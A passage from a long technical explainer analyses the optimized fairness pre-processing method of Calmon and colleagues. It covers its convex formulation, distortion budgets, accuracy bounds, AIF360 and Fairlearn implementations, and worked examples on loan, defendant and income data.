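This answers the objection only for changes that the user has recognised as extreme. A change with a cost of 2 can have a probability of 20%, and the defendant concerned may not consider the change small. Even a probability of 4 in 100,000 means 40 cases per million people. An infinite cost eliminates that risk but leaves the optimisation slightly fewer options.

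### The objection from legal practice

Boswell and Prakash (2020), in *On the Fairness of Fake Data in Legal AI*, reject the method for use in courts. They imagine a defendant, Plato, whose case depends on his number of previous convictions. A system trained on the original data would compare him with real cases that had similar numbers. If the limit on changes to each record is above zero, a system trained on the transformed data can instead compare him with partly random cases, whose facts "never existed outside of the algorithm".

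Boswell and Prakash also object that Calmon and colleagues give no guidance on choosing c. An engineer could set it arbitrarily, without legal oversight, and so influence how cases are decided. In common law countries, only an appeal or a similar procedure can change a decided case. They fear that altered data would shift precedent gradually and unnoticed, because nobody could tell whether a decision was based on original or altered records. They prefer methods that leave the data unchanged and either penalise the model for relying on protected features or correct its output.

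Part of this objection goes too far, because transforming a training set does not reopen anyone's case or change the official records. The mapping is also easier to inspect than Boswell and Prakash suggest, since a court could publish the table and keep a log of every replacement. Their preferred alternatives need similar choices, such as how large the penalty should be or how close to the cut-off a case must be before its outcome changes.

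But the objection about facts is strong, and it is even stronger against a step that Boswell and Prakash do not discuss, in which the method alters the features of new people before the model assesses them. Under the published settings, a defendant with no prior offences could be assessed as someone with one to three. No legal system that lets defendants contest the facts against them could accept that. A user could keep all the features fixed and let only the labels change, but Boswell and Prakash object to altered labels too.

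They are also right that guidance is missing. Calmon and colleagues leave the choice of δ and c to the practitioner, and a conference reviewer also asked for guidelines or default values. Dwork and colleagues faced the same problem with their measure of distance between people. They proposed that it be public and open to debate, and expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. The same could be done with δ and c, which are at least explicit numbers that outsiders can dispute.

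### Writing the costs for a new dataset

The April version of the defendants' data has 36 combinations of features and label, so δ has to assign 1,260 penalties, one for each change from one combination to another. Calmon and colleagues had to choose only seven numbers, because they set penalties for changes to single variables and added them up. These numbers can't be reused for a dataset with different variables, and the budgets also have to be chosen.

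This has made the method awkward to offer as standard software. Fairlearn is an open-source Python toolkit for assessing and improving the fairness of models. The contributor rakesh9177 submitted code to add the method to it in *ENH Optimized Preprocessing Algorithm nips 2016*. A reviewer called the distortion function crucial but "quite tricky", because the user seemed to have to define it for each dataset, and saw no obvious way to make that user-friendly. The code also had more ordinary problems, such as an interface that did not match the rest of the toolkit. The proposal was still open in November 2025.

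Researchers have tried to obtain similarity measures by asking people. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, had 20 people who said they had served on a US jury rate how likely 200 defendants were to re-offend. They assumed that defendants with similar ratings count as similar for fairness purposes, and learned several distances from the ratings. These distances predicted comparisons such as "a is closer to b than to c" better than Euclidean distance did. However, participants differed widely in how their ratings related to their bail decisions. Among the defendants they considered extremely likely to re-offend, some participants would have granted bail to none, and one would have granted it to 76.5%.

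*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) separates the question of who is similar from how differently similar people may be treated. Ten annotators judged similarity within 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of Caucasian defendants from the COMPAS data, without seeing race. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Then 60 other people, half Black and half White, judged whether gaps in predicted risk between similar defendants were acceptable. The typical gap that respondents would accept half the time was 3.9 percentage points in the Black panel and 6.3 in the White panel, but the study does not establish a real difference between the panels.

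Shah's two questions resemble the choice of δ and the choice of c. Shah also found that a model can satisfy such a tolerance without changing how it treats anyone. Pulling all risk scores towards 50% removed every observed violation but left every yes-or-no decision unchanged, and it made the scores much less informative.

People often find comparisons easier than numerical ratings. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn a distance from questions such as "is person i more similar to j or to k?" and allow for mistaken answers. They proved that the learned distance approaches the true one as the number of people grows, if the answers follow their statistical model. In their experiments, a classifier's measured fairness differed by less than 1% between the two distances. However, the answers were simulated,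 and with 120 people and half of all possible questions, they needed about 840,000 answers, compared with the 12,000 that Shah collected from respondents on acceptable gaps. *FairExpand* (2025) addresses the related problem of knowing similarity for only some pairs of people in a network.

None of these studies measures exactly what δ requires, because their respondents compare different people. δ concerns how bad it would be to replace a person's record with a different one. The learned distances are symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, so using one as δ would guarantee the 2c bound. But it would also treat adding an offence to someone's record as exactly as bad as removing one.

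## Preserving the overall distribution and solving for the mapping

Many tables usually satisfy both the group tolerance and the distortion budgets. From these, Calmon and colleagues choose the one whose output has an overall distribution closest to that of the original data, so that a model trained on the altered records will differ little from one trained on the originals. Their example is a bank that already has a policy for approving loans and wants to stay close to it.

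### The full optimisation problem

The table and the original data together determine the altered distribution. To find how common a combination (x̂, ŷ) will be, take the share of each kind of record, multiply it by the probability that the record becomes (x̂, ŷ), and add up the results:

p(x̂, ŷ) = Σ p(d, x, y) × p(x̂, ŷ | d, x, y), summed over all d, x and y.

In the made-up loan table, for example, the share of northern approvals after the mapping is (48 × 0.75 + 6 × 1 + 14 × 0.20) / 200 = 22.4%.

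With the target form of the group constraint, the whole problem is to choose the table p(x̂, ŷ | d, x, y) that minimises

Δ(p_X̂Ŷ, p_XY)

subject to

1. |p(ŷ | d) / p_T(ŷ) − 1| ≤ ε, for every group d and both labels;
2. Σ p(x̂, ŷ | d, x, y) × δ((x, y), (x̂, ŷ)) ≤ c(d, x, y), for every d, x and y, where the sum covers all replacements;
3. no entry of the table is negative, and the entries in each row add up to 1.

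The symbols have these meanings:

- p(x̂, ŷ | d, x, y) is the probability that a record from group d with features x and label y becomes (x̂, ŷ). These entries are the unknowns.
- p_XY is the original distribution of features and label, with the groups pooled, and p_X̂Ŷ is the altered one.
- Δ is the distance between those two distributions, such as total variation or KL divergence.
- As before, p(ŷ | d) is a group's label rate after the mapping, p_T the target, ε the group tolerance, δ the cost of a replacement and c the distortion budget.

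The user chooses Δ, p_T, ε, δ and c. The data supply p(d, x, y), although a finite sample gives only an estimate of it. Calmon and colleagues find it more natural to set bounds on discrimination and individual change, so they constrain those two and minimise Δ. The 80% rule, for instance, suggests a value for ε, but there is no comparable convention for how much total variation is acceptable.

### The solution that the distortion limits exclude

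The distortion limits exist to prevent random replacement, in which every row of the table equals the original pooled distribution:

p(x̂, ŷ | d, x, y) = p_XY(x̂, ŷ), for every d, x and y.

Without the second constraint, this table solves the problem perfectly, because Δ is 0 and the target form holds with ε = 0 if the target is the overall label rate.

Calmon and colleagues object to it especially when a model is applied to new people, because each person's prediction would be based on a stranger's data.

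In the loan example, changing the label counts as a distortion of 1, changing the neighbourhood as 2 and changing both as 3. Random replacement therefore gives an approved northerner an expected distortion of 0.23 × 1 + 0.18 × 2 + 0.32 × 3 = 1.55. A limit of 0.3 rules this out, but a limit of 1.55 for every record would allow it, so the limit has to be tight enough to prevent random replacement.

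### Why the problem is convex

A minimisation problem is convex if any mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, and the mixture's objective value is never higher than the average of the two solutions' values, weighted in the same proportions. A solver can then stop once no small change improves the table, because no better table exists. Many non-convex problems have several local minima, and a solver can get stuck in one that is not the lowest.

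Suppose the computer keeps each loan record unchanged with probability 0.81 and otherwise replaces it at random. This is a mixture of two tables, so its approval gap and expected distortion are weighted averages of theirs. The approval gap between the groups is 30 points if nothing changes and 0 under random replacement, so the mixture's gap is 0.81 × 30 = 24.3 points. For an approved northerner, the expected distortion is 0.19 × 1.55 = 0.29, within the budget of 0.3.

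The averaging works because three quantities are linear in the table's entries, meaning that each is a sum of entries multiplied by fixed numbers:

1. The altered distribution p(x̂, ŷ) uses the shares p(d, x, y) as fixed numbers.
2. Each group's label rate p(ŷ | d) uses the shares of the different kinds of record within that group.
3. The expected distortion of a record uses the costs δ. It is linear whatever costs the user chooses, even if δ is not a metric.

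The distortion limits are therefore linear constraints. With a fixed target, the group constraint is also linear because it requires each label rate to lie between (1 − ε) and (1 + ε) times the target.

The pairwise form looks harder because both rates in the ratio are unknown. But multiplying by the denominator turns it into

p(ŷ | d₁) ≤ (1 + ε) × p(ŷ | d₂),

which is linear again. Applying this to every ordered pair of groups also takes care of the lower limit. Swapping the groups gives p(ŷ | d₁) ≥ p(ŷ | d₂) / (1 + ε), and 1/(1 + ε) is never below 1 − ε. The code that rakesh9177 submitted to Fairlearn implements the constraint as this inequality.

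The objective, and therefore the problem, is convex if Δ is convex in the altered distribution, because that distribution is linear in the mapping. Total variation and KL divergence both qualify, as do the larger families that contain them. Calmon and colleagues also allow quasiconvex measures, for which the set of tables where the measure is at or below any given value is convex, even if the measure itself is not.

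A reviewer of Calmon and colleagues' paper called the convexity obvious, and the proof is indeed short. Convexity is useful in practice because, when a solver finishes, the user knows that any remaining loss comes from the constraints and not from a poor search.

### Total variation and linear programming

With total variation as Δ, the whole problem becomes a linear program, in which the objective and all constraints are linear. The only obstacle is the absolute values in the definition of total variation. A standard device removes them by adding one extra unknown u for each combination of features and label, with two conditions:

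u(x̂, ŷ) ≥ p(x̂, ŷ) − p_XY(x̂, ŷ) and u(x̂, ŷ) ≥ p_XY(x̂, ŷ) − p(x̂, ŷ).

The solver then minimises half the sum of the u's. In the best solution, each u equals the absolute difference, because a larger value would only increase the sum.

With KL divergence, the problem is still convex but no longer linear, because the divergence contains logarithms. In the April 2017 version, the divergence is an average under the original distribution, and it becomes infinite if the mapping eliminates a combination that occurs in the original data. Total variation, by contrast, increases by at most 0.005 when a combination that makes up 0.5% of the records disappears entirely, if those records are spread over combinations that were already in the data. This is a reason for users who care about rare kinds of record to choose KL divergence.

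Calmon and colleagues solved both kinds of problem with CVXPY, an open-source Python package that translates a convex problem into the form a solver needs.

### What the objective misses by pooling the groups

The objective compares distributions after averaging over the protected attribute, so changes in one group can cancel changes in another. The loan data show how far this can go. The made-up table has a total variation of 0.101, but with a tolerance of 0.1 in the pairwise form and a budget of 0.3, a different mapping reduces it to exactly 0. These are the expected numbers of records:

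| | North, approved | North, refused | South, approved | South, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, before | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| Group A, after | 38 | 36 | 9 | 17 |
| Group B, before | 6 | 14 | 24 | 56 |
| Group B, after | 16 | 10 | 27 | 47 |
| Both groups, before | 54 | 46 | 36 | 64 |
| Both groups, after | 54 | 46 | 36 | 64 |

In group A, 8 of the 48 approved northerners become refused northerners and 2 become refused southerners. 4 refused northerners move south, and 3 approved southerners become refused. In group B, 4 refused northerners become approved and 3 approved southerners move north. Of the 56 refused southerners, 6 become approved southerners and 3 become approved northerners. No row has an expected distortion above 0.292. The approval rates are 47% and 43%, which is within the tolerance.

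The mapping leaves the overall distribution unchanged but alters 33 of the 200 records. Within each group, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is 0.13. This distance could not be smaller with these label rates, because the 13-point fall in group A's approval rate is enough to produce a distance of 0.13 by itself.

If a bank deletes the group column before training, its model learns only from the pooled data, whose distribution is the same as before the mapping. The model would therefore estimate the same approval chances from the altered records as from the originals, 54% in the north and 36% in the south. The mapping can then reduce the gap only by altering the features of new applicants that the model takes as input. A model that uses the group column would learn different chances for the two groups.

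Several tables can also tie for the best objective, for example when more than one gives a Δ of 0. Which applicants have their records changed then depends on the solver. A user could break the tie by choosing the table with the lowest average distortion.

### Does a small distributional change guarantee a useful model?

Another reviewer of Calmon and colleagues' paper asked whether a small KL divergence provably preserves a classifier's usefulness. The reviewer suspected that the loss could be large even when the divergence is small, and that the answer would depend on the class of models.

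If the total variation distance between the distributions of the original and altered data is τ, the probability of any event differs between them by at most τ. One such event is a wrong prediction by a fixed model that does not use the group column. The error rate of any such model, whatever its class, therefore differs by at most τ between the original and altered data.

Training on the altered data can add a second τ. Let f be the model in some class with the lowest error on the altered data, and g the one with the lowest error on the original data. Then

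error of f on the original data
≤ error of f on the altered data + τ
≤ error of g on the altered data + τ
≤ error of g on the original data + 2τ.

A model trained on the altered data is therefore at most 2τ less accurate than the best model of the same class. This assumes that there is enough data for training to find the best model, and that the model receives unaltered features when used.

#### What the published values imply

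In the April experiment on defendants, with ε = 0.1 and a distortion budget of 0.5, Calmon and colleagues report a KL divergence of 0.021. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on total variation:

total variation ≤ √(KL / 2) = √(0.021 / 2) ≈ 0.10.

The formula requires the KL divergence in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Calmon and colleagues do not state the unit of their value, but their proofs use natural logarithms. If the value were in bits, the limit would be about 0.085. The made-up loan table also has a KL divergence of about 0.021, and its total variation is 0.101, so the inequality can be nearly exact.

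A limit of 0.10 is not very reassuring, because it allows accuracy to fall by up to 20 percentage points after retraining. A model that was right 70% of the time could become no better than a coin toss. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the divergence alone isn't enough to establish that.

The guarantee is stronger for the income data. With ε = 0.15, the sum of absolute differences was 0.014, so the total variation was 0.007. A model that ignores race and gender would lose at most 1.4 points.

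Both guarantees concern average accuracy over everyone. A total variation of 0.01 is enough to scramble the data for a type of applicant that makes up 1% of the dataset, with little effect on the average. The guarantees also do not cover the classifiers in the December experiments, because those use the protected attribute. The distributions within each group matter for these classifiers, and the pooled objective does not limit how much those distributions change.

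Accuracy here also means agreement with the recorded labels. If loan officers were too strict with one group, a model that is fairer than they were can score lower on accuracy because it disagrees with their decisions.

#### Farokhi's bound

Farokhi (2021), in *Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter*, proved a bound that uses distances within groups. Farokhi considers a fixed model M that receives altered features X̃ in place of the true features X, while the true label Y stays the same. The function ℓ scores how close a prediction is to the label, and its values must lie between −σ and σ. The protected attribute is S. The average score then changes by a limited amount:

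|E[ℓ(M(X̃), Y)] − E[ℓ(M(X), Y)]| ≤ 2σ × E[d_TV(P̃_S, P_S)].

Here P_S is the joint distribution of features and label within group S, P̃_S is the same distribution after the features have changed, and d_TV is the total variation distance. The expectation on the right averages the distance over the groups, weighted by size.

The proof first multiplies the score by the ratio of the two distributions, so that both averages are taken over the same distribution. It then uses the fact that the score's absolute value is at most σ. Since the proof handles each group separately, the bound also holds for a model that uses group membership.

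For accuracy, Farokhi sets σ to 1 and concludes that the share of correct predictions changes by at most twice the average distance. This limit can be halved to the average distance itself, because accuracy scores are 0 or 1, and subtracting one half from each puts them between −½ and ½ without changing the difference between the two averages.

The loan mapping that preserves the overall distribution switches the neighbourhoods of 6 of the 100 applicants in each group. If a fixed model receives the new neighbourhoods and the bank compares its predictions with the original labels, the distance within each group is 0.06. Farokhi's result limits the change in accuracy to 12 percentage points, and the sharper version limits it to 6. The pooled objective of Calmon and colleagues is 0 for the same mapping, so it does not reflect this loss.

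Because of its assumptions, the bound does not apply to unbounded losses such as logarithmic loss, which grows without limit when a model is confidently wrong. It also assumes that the model stays fixed, whereas Calmon and colleagues train a new one on altered labels. Farokhi tested the approach on nearly 49,000 census records, with working hours and education as features and gender as the protected attribute. Farokhi plotted the theoretical bounds on unfairness and loss of utility against each other but did not measure the accuracy of a trained model, so it is unclear how close actual losses come to the bound.

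Farokhi also uses a different fairness constraint, which requires the features to have similar distributions in both groups. For any model that uses only those features, the rate of any prediction then differs between the groups by at most twice the total variation distance between their feature distributions. Calmon and colleagues constrain only the labels, which leaves more freedom to keep informative features but gives no such guarantee.

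### How the table grows

The table has one row for each combination of group, features and label, and one column for each possible replacement. Writing |D|, |X| and |Y| for the numbers of groups, feature combinations and labels, the number of unknowns is

|D| × |X|² × |Y|².

The features enter squared because every combination can in principle become every other.

| Data | Feature combinations | Unknowns |
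|---|---|---|
| Loan example, two groups | 2 | 32 |
| Defendants, December version, two groups | 18 | 2,592 |
| Defendants, April version, four groups | 18 | 5,184 |
| Ten yes-or-no features, two groups | 1,024 | 8,388,608 |
| Twenty yes-or-no features, two groups | 1,048,576 | 8.8 trillion |

Each additional yes-or-no feature multiplies the number of unknowns by four, and the time needed to solve the problem can grow even faster. Farokhi's linear program does not change the labels and has only 2|X|² unknowns, but the worst-case time to solve it with an interior-point method, a common type of algorithm, grows with the sixth power of |X|. One more yes-or-no feature doubles |X| and multiplies that time by 64.

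This is why the published experiments group defendants into three age bands and people in the income data by decade of age. At that size, Calmon and colleagues could run everything in minutes on a laptop. According to the notes for their software, users should convert numeric attributes into categories and keep the number of categories low.

Coarse categories also discard information. Defendants with four and with fourteen prior offences fall into the same band, so neither the mapping nor a model trained on its output can distinguish between them. The objective does not measure this loss, because it compares the altered data with data that are already in bands.

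Strict distortion limits can make the problem smaller, because any replacement they forbid has a probability of 0 and the user can leave it out before solving. The zero limits for the income data have this effect. A dataset with many features would need equally strict limits, or some other way of searching only part of the table.

### The software

AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) is an open-source Python toolkit from IBM for measuring and reducing bias. It includes the method as a class named OptimPreproc, which IBM adapted from Calmon's original code. According to IBM's *Source code for aif360.algorithms.preprocessing.optim_preproc* (2018), the user supplies a solver class, normally the toolkit's own OptTools, and four options:

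| Option | Meaning | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| `distortion_fun` | Function that returns the cost of each replacement | δ |
| `clist` | Cost thresholds that separate acceptable from unwanted changes | none |
| `dlist` | Highest probability of exceeding each threshold | c |
| `epsilon` | Group tolerance | ε |

The budget c corresponds to `dlist`, not `clist`, despite the names. In the April experiment on income data, the thresholds in `clist` are 0.9, 1.9 and 2.9, and the corresponding probabilities in `dlist` are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.

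These options limit the probability of unwanted changes. They cannot limit expected distortion, as Calmon and colleagues did for the defendants, and a single `dlist` applies to all records, so the limits cannot differ by race. In the Fairlearn version by rakesh9177, a limit on mean distortion remains only as disabled code. A user who needs such a limit has to write a different solver class.

The class ignores two of its inputs. It accepts definitions of a privileged and an unprivileged group, but equalises label rates across all combinations of the protected attributes in the dataset instead. It also ignores instance weights, which let some records count more than others, and sets them all to 1 in its output, so any earlier reweighing is lost. The code issues a warning in both cases, and the AIF360 documentation still describes the group definitions as unused.

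The `transform_Y` switch determines whether the labels change. If it is on, which is the default, the code draws new features and a new label for each record from the full table. If it is off, a setting meant for new people whose labels are unknown, the code computes a table for the features alone and leaves the labels as they are. The Fairlearn version has the same switch but leaves it off by default, so moving code from one toolkit to the other could leave the training labels unchanged without warning. In AIF360, the user can also set a random seed to make the draws repeatable.

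A tutorial for AI Fairness 360 applies the class to German credit data, with age as the protected attribute and a tolerance of 0.01. The favourable outcome was 12.1 percentage points less common in the unprivileged age group before the mapping and 1.8 points more common afterwards. That tolerance allows the expected rates to differ by at most one point, so the excess probably comes from chance in the draws. The solver's reported objective was 0.000000. As in the loan example, the pooled distribution stayed the same while the label rates within the groups changed.

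The latest release of AIF360 is version 0.6.1, dated April 8, 2024 on piwheels. DepScope, a service that checks software packages, still listed it as the newest version in May 2026 and gave the project a maintenance score of 0.

Lale, a Python library for building machine-learning pipelines, has a wrapper around the AIF360 class. Its documentation labels the wrapper "Work-in-progress, not covered in successful test yet". The wrapper's options are empty by default, but the AIF360 code needs all four settings, so users still have to write their own distortion function.

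## How the parameters trade off group fairness, individual change and utility

Lowering the group tolerance ε requires more changes to the data, but lowering the distortion budget c restricts those changes. If both limits are too strict, no mapping satisfies them and the problem is infeasible. If they are barely loose enough, a mapping exists but may have to change the overall distribution. A reduced version of the loan example shows where each of these cases begins.

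### A worked example with no features

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the bank approved 60% of group A and 30% of group B. The data contain no other features. Changing a label counts as a distortion of 1, so c is the maximum probability that the mapping changes any one label. The group constraint takes the pairwise form. Since the label is the only variable left, the total variation distance equals the change in the overall approval rate, which starts at 45%.

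The mapping closes the gap by turning approvals into refusals in group A and refusals into approvals in group B. With a budget of c, group A's rate can fall to 0.6(1 − c) and group B's can rise to 0.3 + 0.7c. A mapping therefore exists only if

0.6(1 − c) ≤ (1 + ε)(0.3 + 0.7c), or c ≥ 0.3(1 − ε) / (1.3 + 0.7ε).

The matching condition on refusals is no stricter here. With ε = 0.1, the smallest possible budget is 0.27 / 1.37 = 0.197.

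With a budget of 0.20, a mapping exists, but none preserves the overall approval rate. Group A's rate can fall no lower than 48%, so group B's has to reach 48 / 1.1 = 43.6%. The average is then 45.8%, about 0.8 percentage points above the original 45%. With a budget of 0.214, group A's rate can fall to 47.1%, so group B's needs to reach only 42.9%, and the average stays at 45%.

| Group tolerance ε | No mapping exists if c is below | Overall rate can stay at 45% if c is at least | Group rates at that point |
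|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.231 | 0.250 | 45% and 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.197 | 0.214 | 47.1% and 42.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.153 | 0.167 | 50% and 40% |

If the overall rate is to stay the same, even the loosest of these tolerances, which corresponds to the 80% rule, requires the mapping to withdraw one in six of group A's approvals. In each row, the overall rate differs between the two thresholds by at most slightly more than one percentage point. The main conflict in this example is therefore between ε and c, and utility has little effect on the trade-off.

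Raising the budget above the second threshold does not improve utility further, but it allows pointless changes. With c = 0.5, a mapping could change 45% of all labels, in both directions within each group, and still give both groups an approval rate of 45%. The objective would be 0, the same as for the mapping that changes only 12.9% of labels.

With a target of 45% and a tolerance of 0.048, the target form allows the same ratio of 1.1 between the groups. But it has no solution below a budget of 0.214, because it requires group A's rate to fall to 47.1% or lower.

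#### Diminishing returns

A reviewer of Calmon and colleagues' paper wanted them to discuss what convexity means for the trade-off. One consequence is that, for a fixed ε, equal increases in the budget c lower the best achievable Δ by no more each time than the time before. If a fair coin toss decides for each record whether to use the best table for a budget of 0.2 or the best table for 0.3, the mixture meets a budget of 0.25, and its Δ is at most the average of the two tables' values. The best table for 0.25 is at least as good as this mixture, so a plot of the lowest possible Δ against c never gets steeper as c grows.

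In the worked example with ε = 0.1, each additional 0.01 of budget reduces the shift in the overall rate by about 0.006 until the shift reaches zero. The same argument applies to ε in the target form. It is not guaranteed to hold for ε in the pairwise form, because there the tolerance multiplies a rate that depends on the mapping.

#### What features add

The first threshold stays at 0.197 when the loan example includes neighbourhoods again, because only label changes bring the approval rates closer together. Moving applicants between neighbourhoods uses up budget without helping to make the problem feasible.

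The second threshold rises, however, because the mapping must now preserve the mix of neighbourhoods and labels. If it withdraws approvals from northerners in group A, it must replace them with new approvals in the north, and the bank refused only 14 northerners from group B. It therefore has to move some records between neighbourhoods, with a distortion of 2 each. A budget of 0.214 is too small for this. The mapping that preserved the full loan distribution exactly had rows with an expected distortion of up to 0.292.

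### Unequal groups and unequal budgets

Group sizes don't affect whether a mapping exists, because the constraint compares rates, but they can have a large effect on utility. Suppose group A makes up 900 of 1,000 applicants, so the overall approval rate is 57%. With ε = 0.1 and c = 0.2, group B's rate can rise only to 44%, so group A's has to fall to 48.4% to come within the tolerance. The overall rate drops by 9 percentage points. In expectation, 104 people in group A lose an approval and 14 in group B gain one.

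To keep the overall rate at 57%, group B's rate would have to rise to 53.2% and group A's would have to fall to 57.4%. This requires a budget of 0.331 for refused applicants in group B and 0.043 for approved applicants in group A. About 23 people would lose an approval and 23 would gain one. A single budget of 0.2 takes approvals away from more than four times as many people, although it looks more cautious.

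The method allows such separate budgets. The user can also set the budget to 0 for refused applicants in group A and approved applicants in group B. Changing their labels would only widen the gap, but a large common budget would allow it. With equal groups and ε = 0.1, budgets of 0.214 for group A's approvals and 0.184 for group B's refusals are enough to keep the overall approval rate at 45%.

In the December 2017 experiment by Calmon and colleagues, the budget of 0.4 for African-American defendants lets the mapping remove at most a fifth of their "re-offended" labels at the stated penalty. A tolerance of 0.05 is then feasible if the recorded re-offending rate for African-American defendants is at most 1.05 / 0.8 = 1.31 times the Caucasian rate. With a budget of 0.3 for both groups, this limit would be 1.24.

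The drawback of separate budgets is that their settings treat people differently by race, whereas with a common budget any difference in treatment results from the optimisation.

### When nobody may lose a favourable label

A user may decide that the mapping must never turn an approval into a refusal. In the example with equal groups, group A's approval rate then cannot fall below 60%, so group B's has to rise towards it. The constraint covers both approvals and refusals. With ε = 0.1, the limit on approvals requires group B's approval rate to reach 60 / 1.1 = 54.5%. The limit on refusals is stricter. Group A's refusal rate is 40%, so group B's can be at most 44%, and its approval rate has to reach 56%. The overall approval rate rises from 45% to 58%.

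The user can also choose a compromise by giving group A's approvals a small budget. These are the results for ε = 0.1:

| Budget for group A's approvals | Budget needed for group B's refusals | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.214 | 0.184 | 47.1% | 42.9% | 45.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.277 | 54.0% | 49.4% | 51.7% |
| 0 | 0.371 | 60.0% | 56.0% | 58.0% |

Protecting group A completely therefore changes the distribution by 13 percentage points, compared with at most one point when the mapping can change labels in both directions. If the favourable outcome is scarce, such as a university place, the actual acceptance rate cannot rise in this way, so the institution would have to apply a stricter cut-off to the predictions of a model trained on these labels.

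With the target form, a target of 45% and a tolerance of 0.1, a ban on new refusals makes the problem infeasible whatever the budget. Group A's rate would have to fall to 49.5% or lower, but the ban keeps it at 60% or above.

### Results for the defendants' data

In the April 2017 experiment, on about 5,000 defendants' records, Calmon and colleagues first fixed c at 0.25 and varied ε. When they lowered ε to around 0.2, they could no longer find a mapping. Above 0.59, the original data already satisfied the constraint. Between these values, the KL divergence changed smoothly with ε.

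The upper limit calculated from the published label rates is slightly higher, at 0.593 / 0.367 − 1 = 0.62. Just below that value, a tiny change to the data is enough, so the divergence is almost zero, which may explain the difference.

Calmon and colleagues then used c = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, and obtained a KL divergence of 0.021. The last column of this table can be calculated from their rates because the mapping could add almost no "re-offended" labels.

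| Group | "Re-offended" before | "Re-offended" after | Share of these labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 0.593 | 0.404 | 32% |
| Caucasian men | 0.430 | 0.404 | 6% |
| African-American women | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0% |
| Caucasian women | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0% |

As with the ban on new refusals, one group's rate is fixed and limits the others. The rate for Caucasian women stays at 0.367, so no group's rate can exceed 0.367 × 1.1 = 0.404. Both groups of men end up at this limit, and African-American women were already below it.

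As in the loan example, the constraint on the unfavourable label is stricter. If the tolerance of 0.1 applied only to the favourable label, "did not re-offend", the men's favourable rate would have to reach 0.633 / 1.1 = 0.575. The constraint on "re-offended" raises that minimum to 0.596.

#### A discrepancy in the stated cost

The stated cost of 2 for removing a "re-offended" label is too high to fit the published results at either budget. If the cost is k, the rate for African-American men cannot fall below 0.593(1 − c/k), and comparing this with 0.367 gives the smallest feasible tolerance:

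| Cost of removing the label | Smallest feasible ε with c = 0.25 | Smallest feasible ε with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 4 (2 squared) | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Only a cost of about 1 is consistent with the problem becoming infeasible near 0.2 with the smaller budget and having a solution at 0.1 with the larger one. Repeating the second run with the costs given in the text requires a budget of at least 0.64.

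#### Which defendants' records changed

The largest reductions were among African-American men. The mapping changed the records of young Caucasian men who had re-offended in the same ways as those of their African-American counterparts, either removing the re-offending label or moving them to the 25–45 age band, but with lower probabilities. Records of young African-American men who had not re-offended mostly stayed the same, although some also moved to the 25–45 band.

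The objective plausibly explains these moves. Removing the re-offending label from young men leaves the data with too many young people who did not re-offend. Shifting some of them to the next age band spreads the surplus over more combinations, which reduces the KL divergence.

The recorded rate of re-offending, averaged over race and gender, necessarily fell. Calmon and colleagues based the detailed comparison on a single random draw and left out combinations with fewer than 20 people, so small differences between subgroups may be due to chance.

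### Results for the income data

For the Adult data, Calmon and colleagues used the target form with ε = 0.15. The absolute differences between the original and altered distributions added up to 0.014, a total variation distance of 0.007.

The mapping raised the share of high incomes among women, which had been much lower than among men. The increase was largest for well-educated older women and for younger women with only eight years of education. Other younger women gained less. The share fell among men, but by much smaller amounts. It rose slightly among minorities. Calmon and colleagues say the results for minorities and women differ partly because the minority group includes both men and women.

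A total variation of 0.007 means the overall share of high incomes moved by at most 0.7 percentage points, so the mapping must have lowered nearly as many income labels as it raised. Since the percentage change was much smaller for men, there must be more of them in the data. The share of high incomes falls slightly in the larger group and rises much more in the smaller one, as in the loan example with 900 applicants in group A.

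The overall distribution changed so little partly because the mapping could lower income labels as well as raise them, whereas it could hardly add "re-offended" labels to the defendants' data. The two experiments measured change differently, so 0.014 and 0.021 are not directly comparable.

The tolerance applies to the four combinations of race and gender, not to smaller subgroups. Calmon and colleagues point out that, with a tolerance of 0.15, the share of high incomes can therefore still change by more than 15% for women of a particular age and education. A user can promise the limit only for the four larger groups.

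### Choosing ε and c

The method lets a user set a separate tolerance for each label and ordered pair of groups, and a separate budget for each kind of record. For the April version of the defendants' data, that makes 24 tolerances and 144 budgets. Calmon and colleagues used one tolerance, ε, and one budget, c. A reviewer considered the amount of tuning a limitation. The published paper recommends basing ε on legal rules and consultation but gives no guidance on choosing c, an omission that Boswell and Prakash criticised.

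It makes sense to first rule out changes that the user would never accept, such as adding an offence to someone's record. As the loan example shows, these prohibitions can affect the result more than moderate changes in ε or c. The user can then set ε to suit the purpose of the mapping. If the aim is only to meet the 80% rule for the favourable label, African-American men in the defendants' data need a favourable rate of 0.8 × 0.633 = 0.506. The mapping would have to remove 17% of their "re-offended" labels instead of 32%, and the other three groups would need no change.

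With those choices made, the user can solve the problem for a range of budgets and find both thresholds. The lower one is the least individual change needed to meet the tolerance, and the upper one is the point beyond which further change stops helping. A budget between them is reasonable if the shift in the overall distribution is small. Publishing the whole curve would let others see the effect of a stricter or looser budget. Calmon and colleagues note that a looser distortion limit, if the practitioner finds it acceptable, could make the resulting classifiers more accurate.

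But the thresholds only show what the data require, not whether a given probability of change is fair to the person concerned. In the loan example with ε = 0.1, the bank would have to justify withdrawing a recorded approval from one in five approved applicants in group A. If it can't, the budget has to stay below 0.197 and the tolerance has to rise.

IBM's class in AIF360 and the Fairlearn code by rakesh9177 each take a single tolerance, so a user who wants to constrain only the favourable label has to change the code.

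#### Leaving room for chance

The optimisation often pushes the expected rates up to the tolerance, as it did for the male defendants. But the computer draws each replacement at random, so the actual rates vary around the expected ones. In the loan example with 100 applicants in each group and ε = 0.1, the expected gap is 4.3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a randomised dataset exceeds the tolerance roughly half the time.

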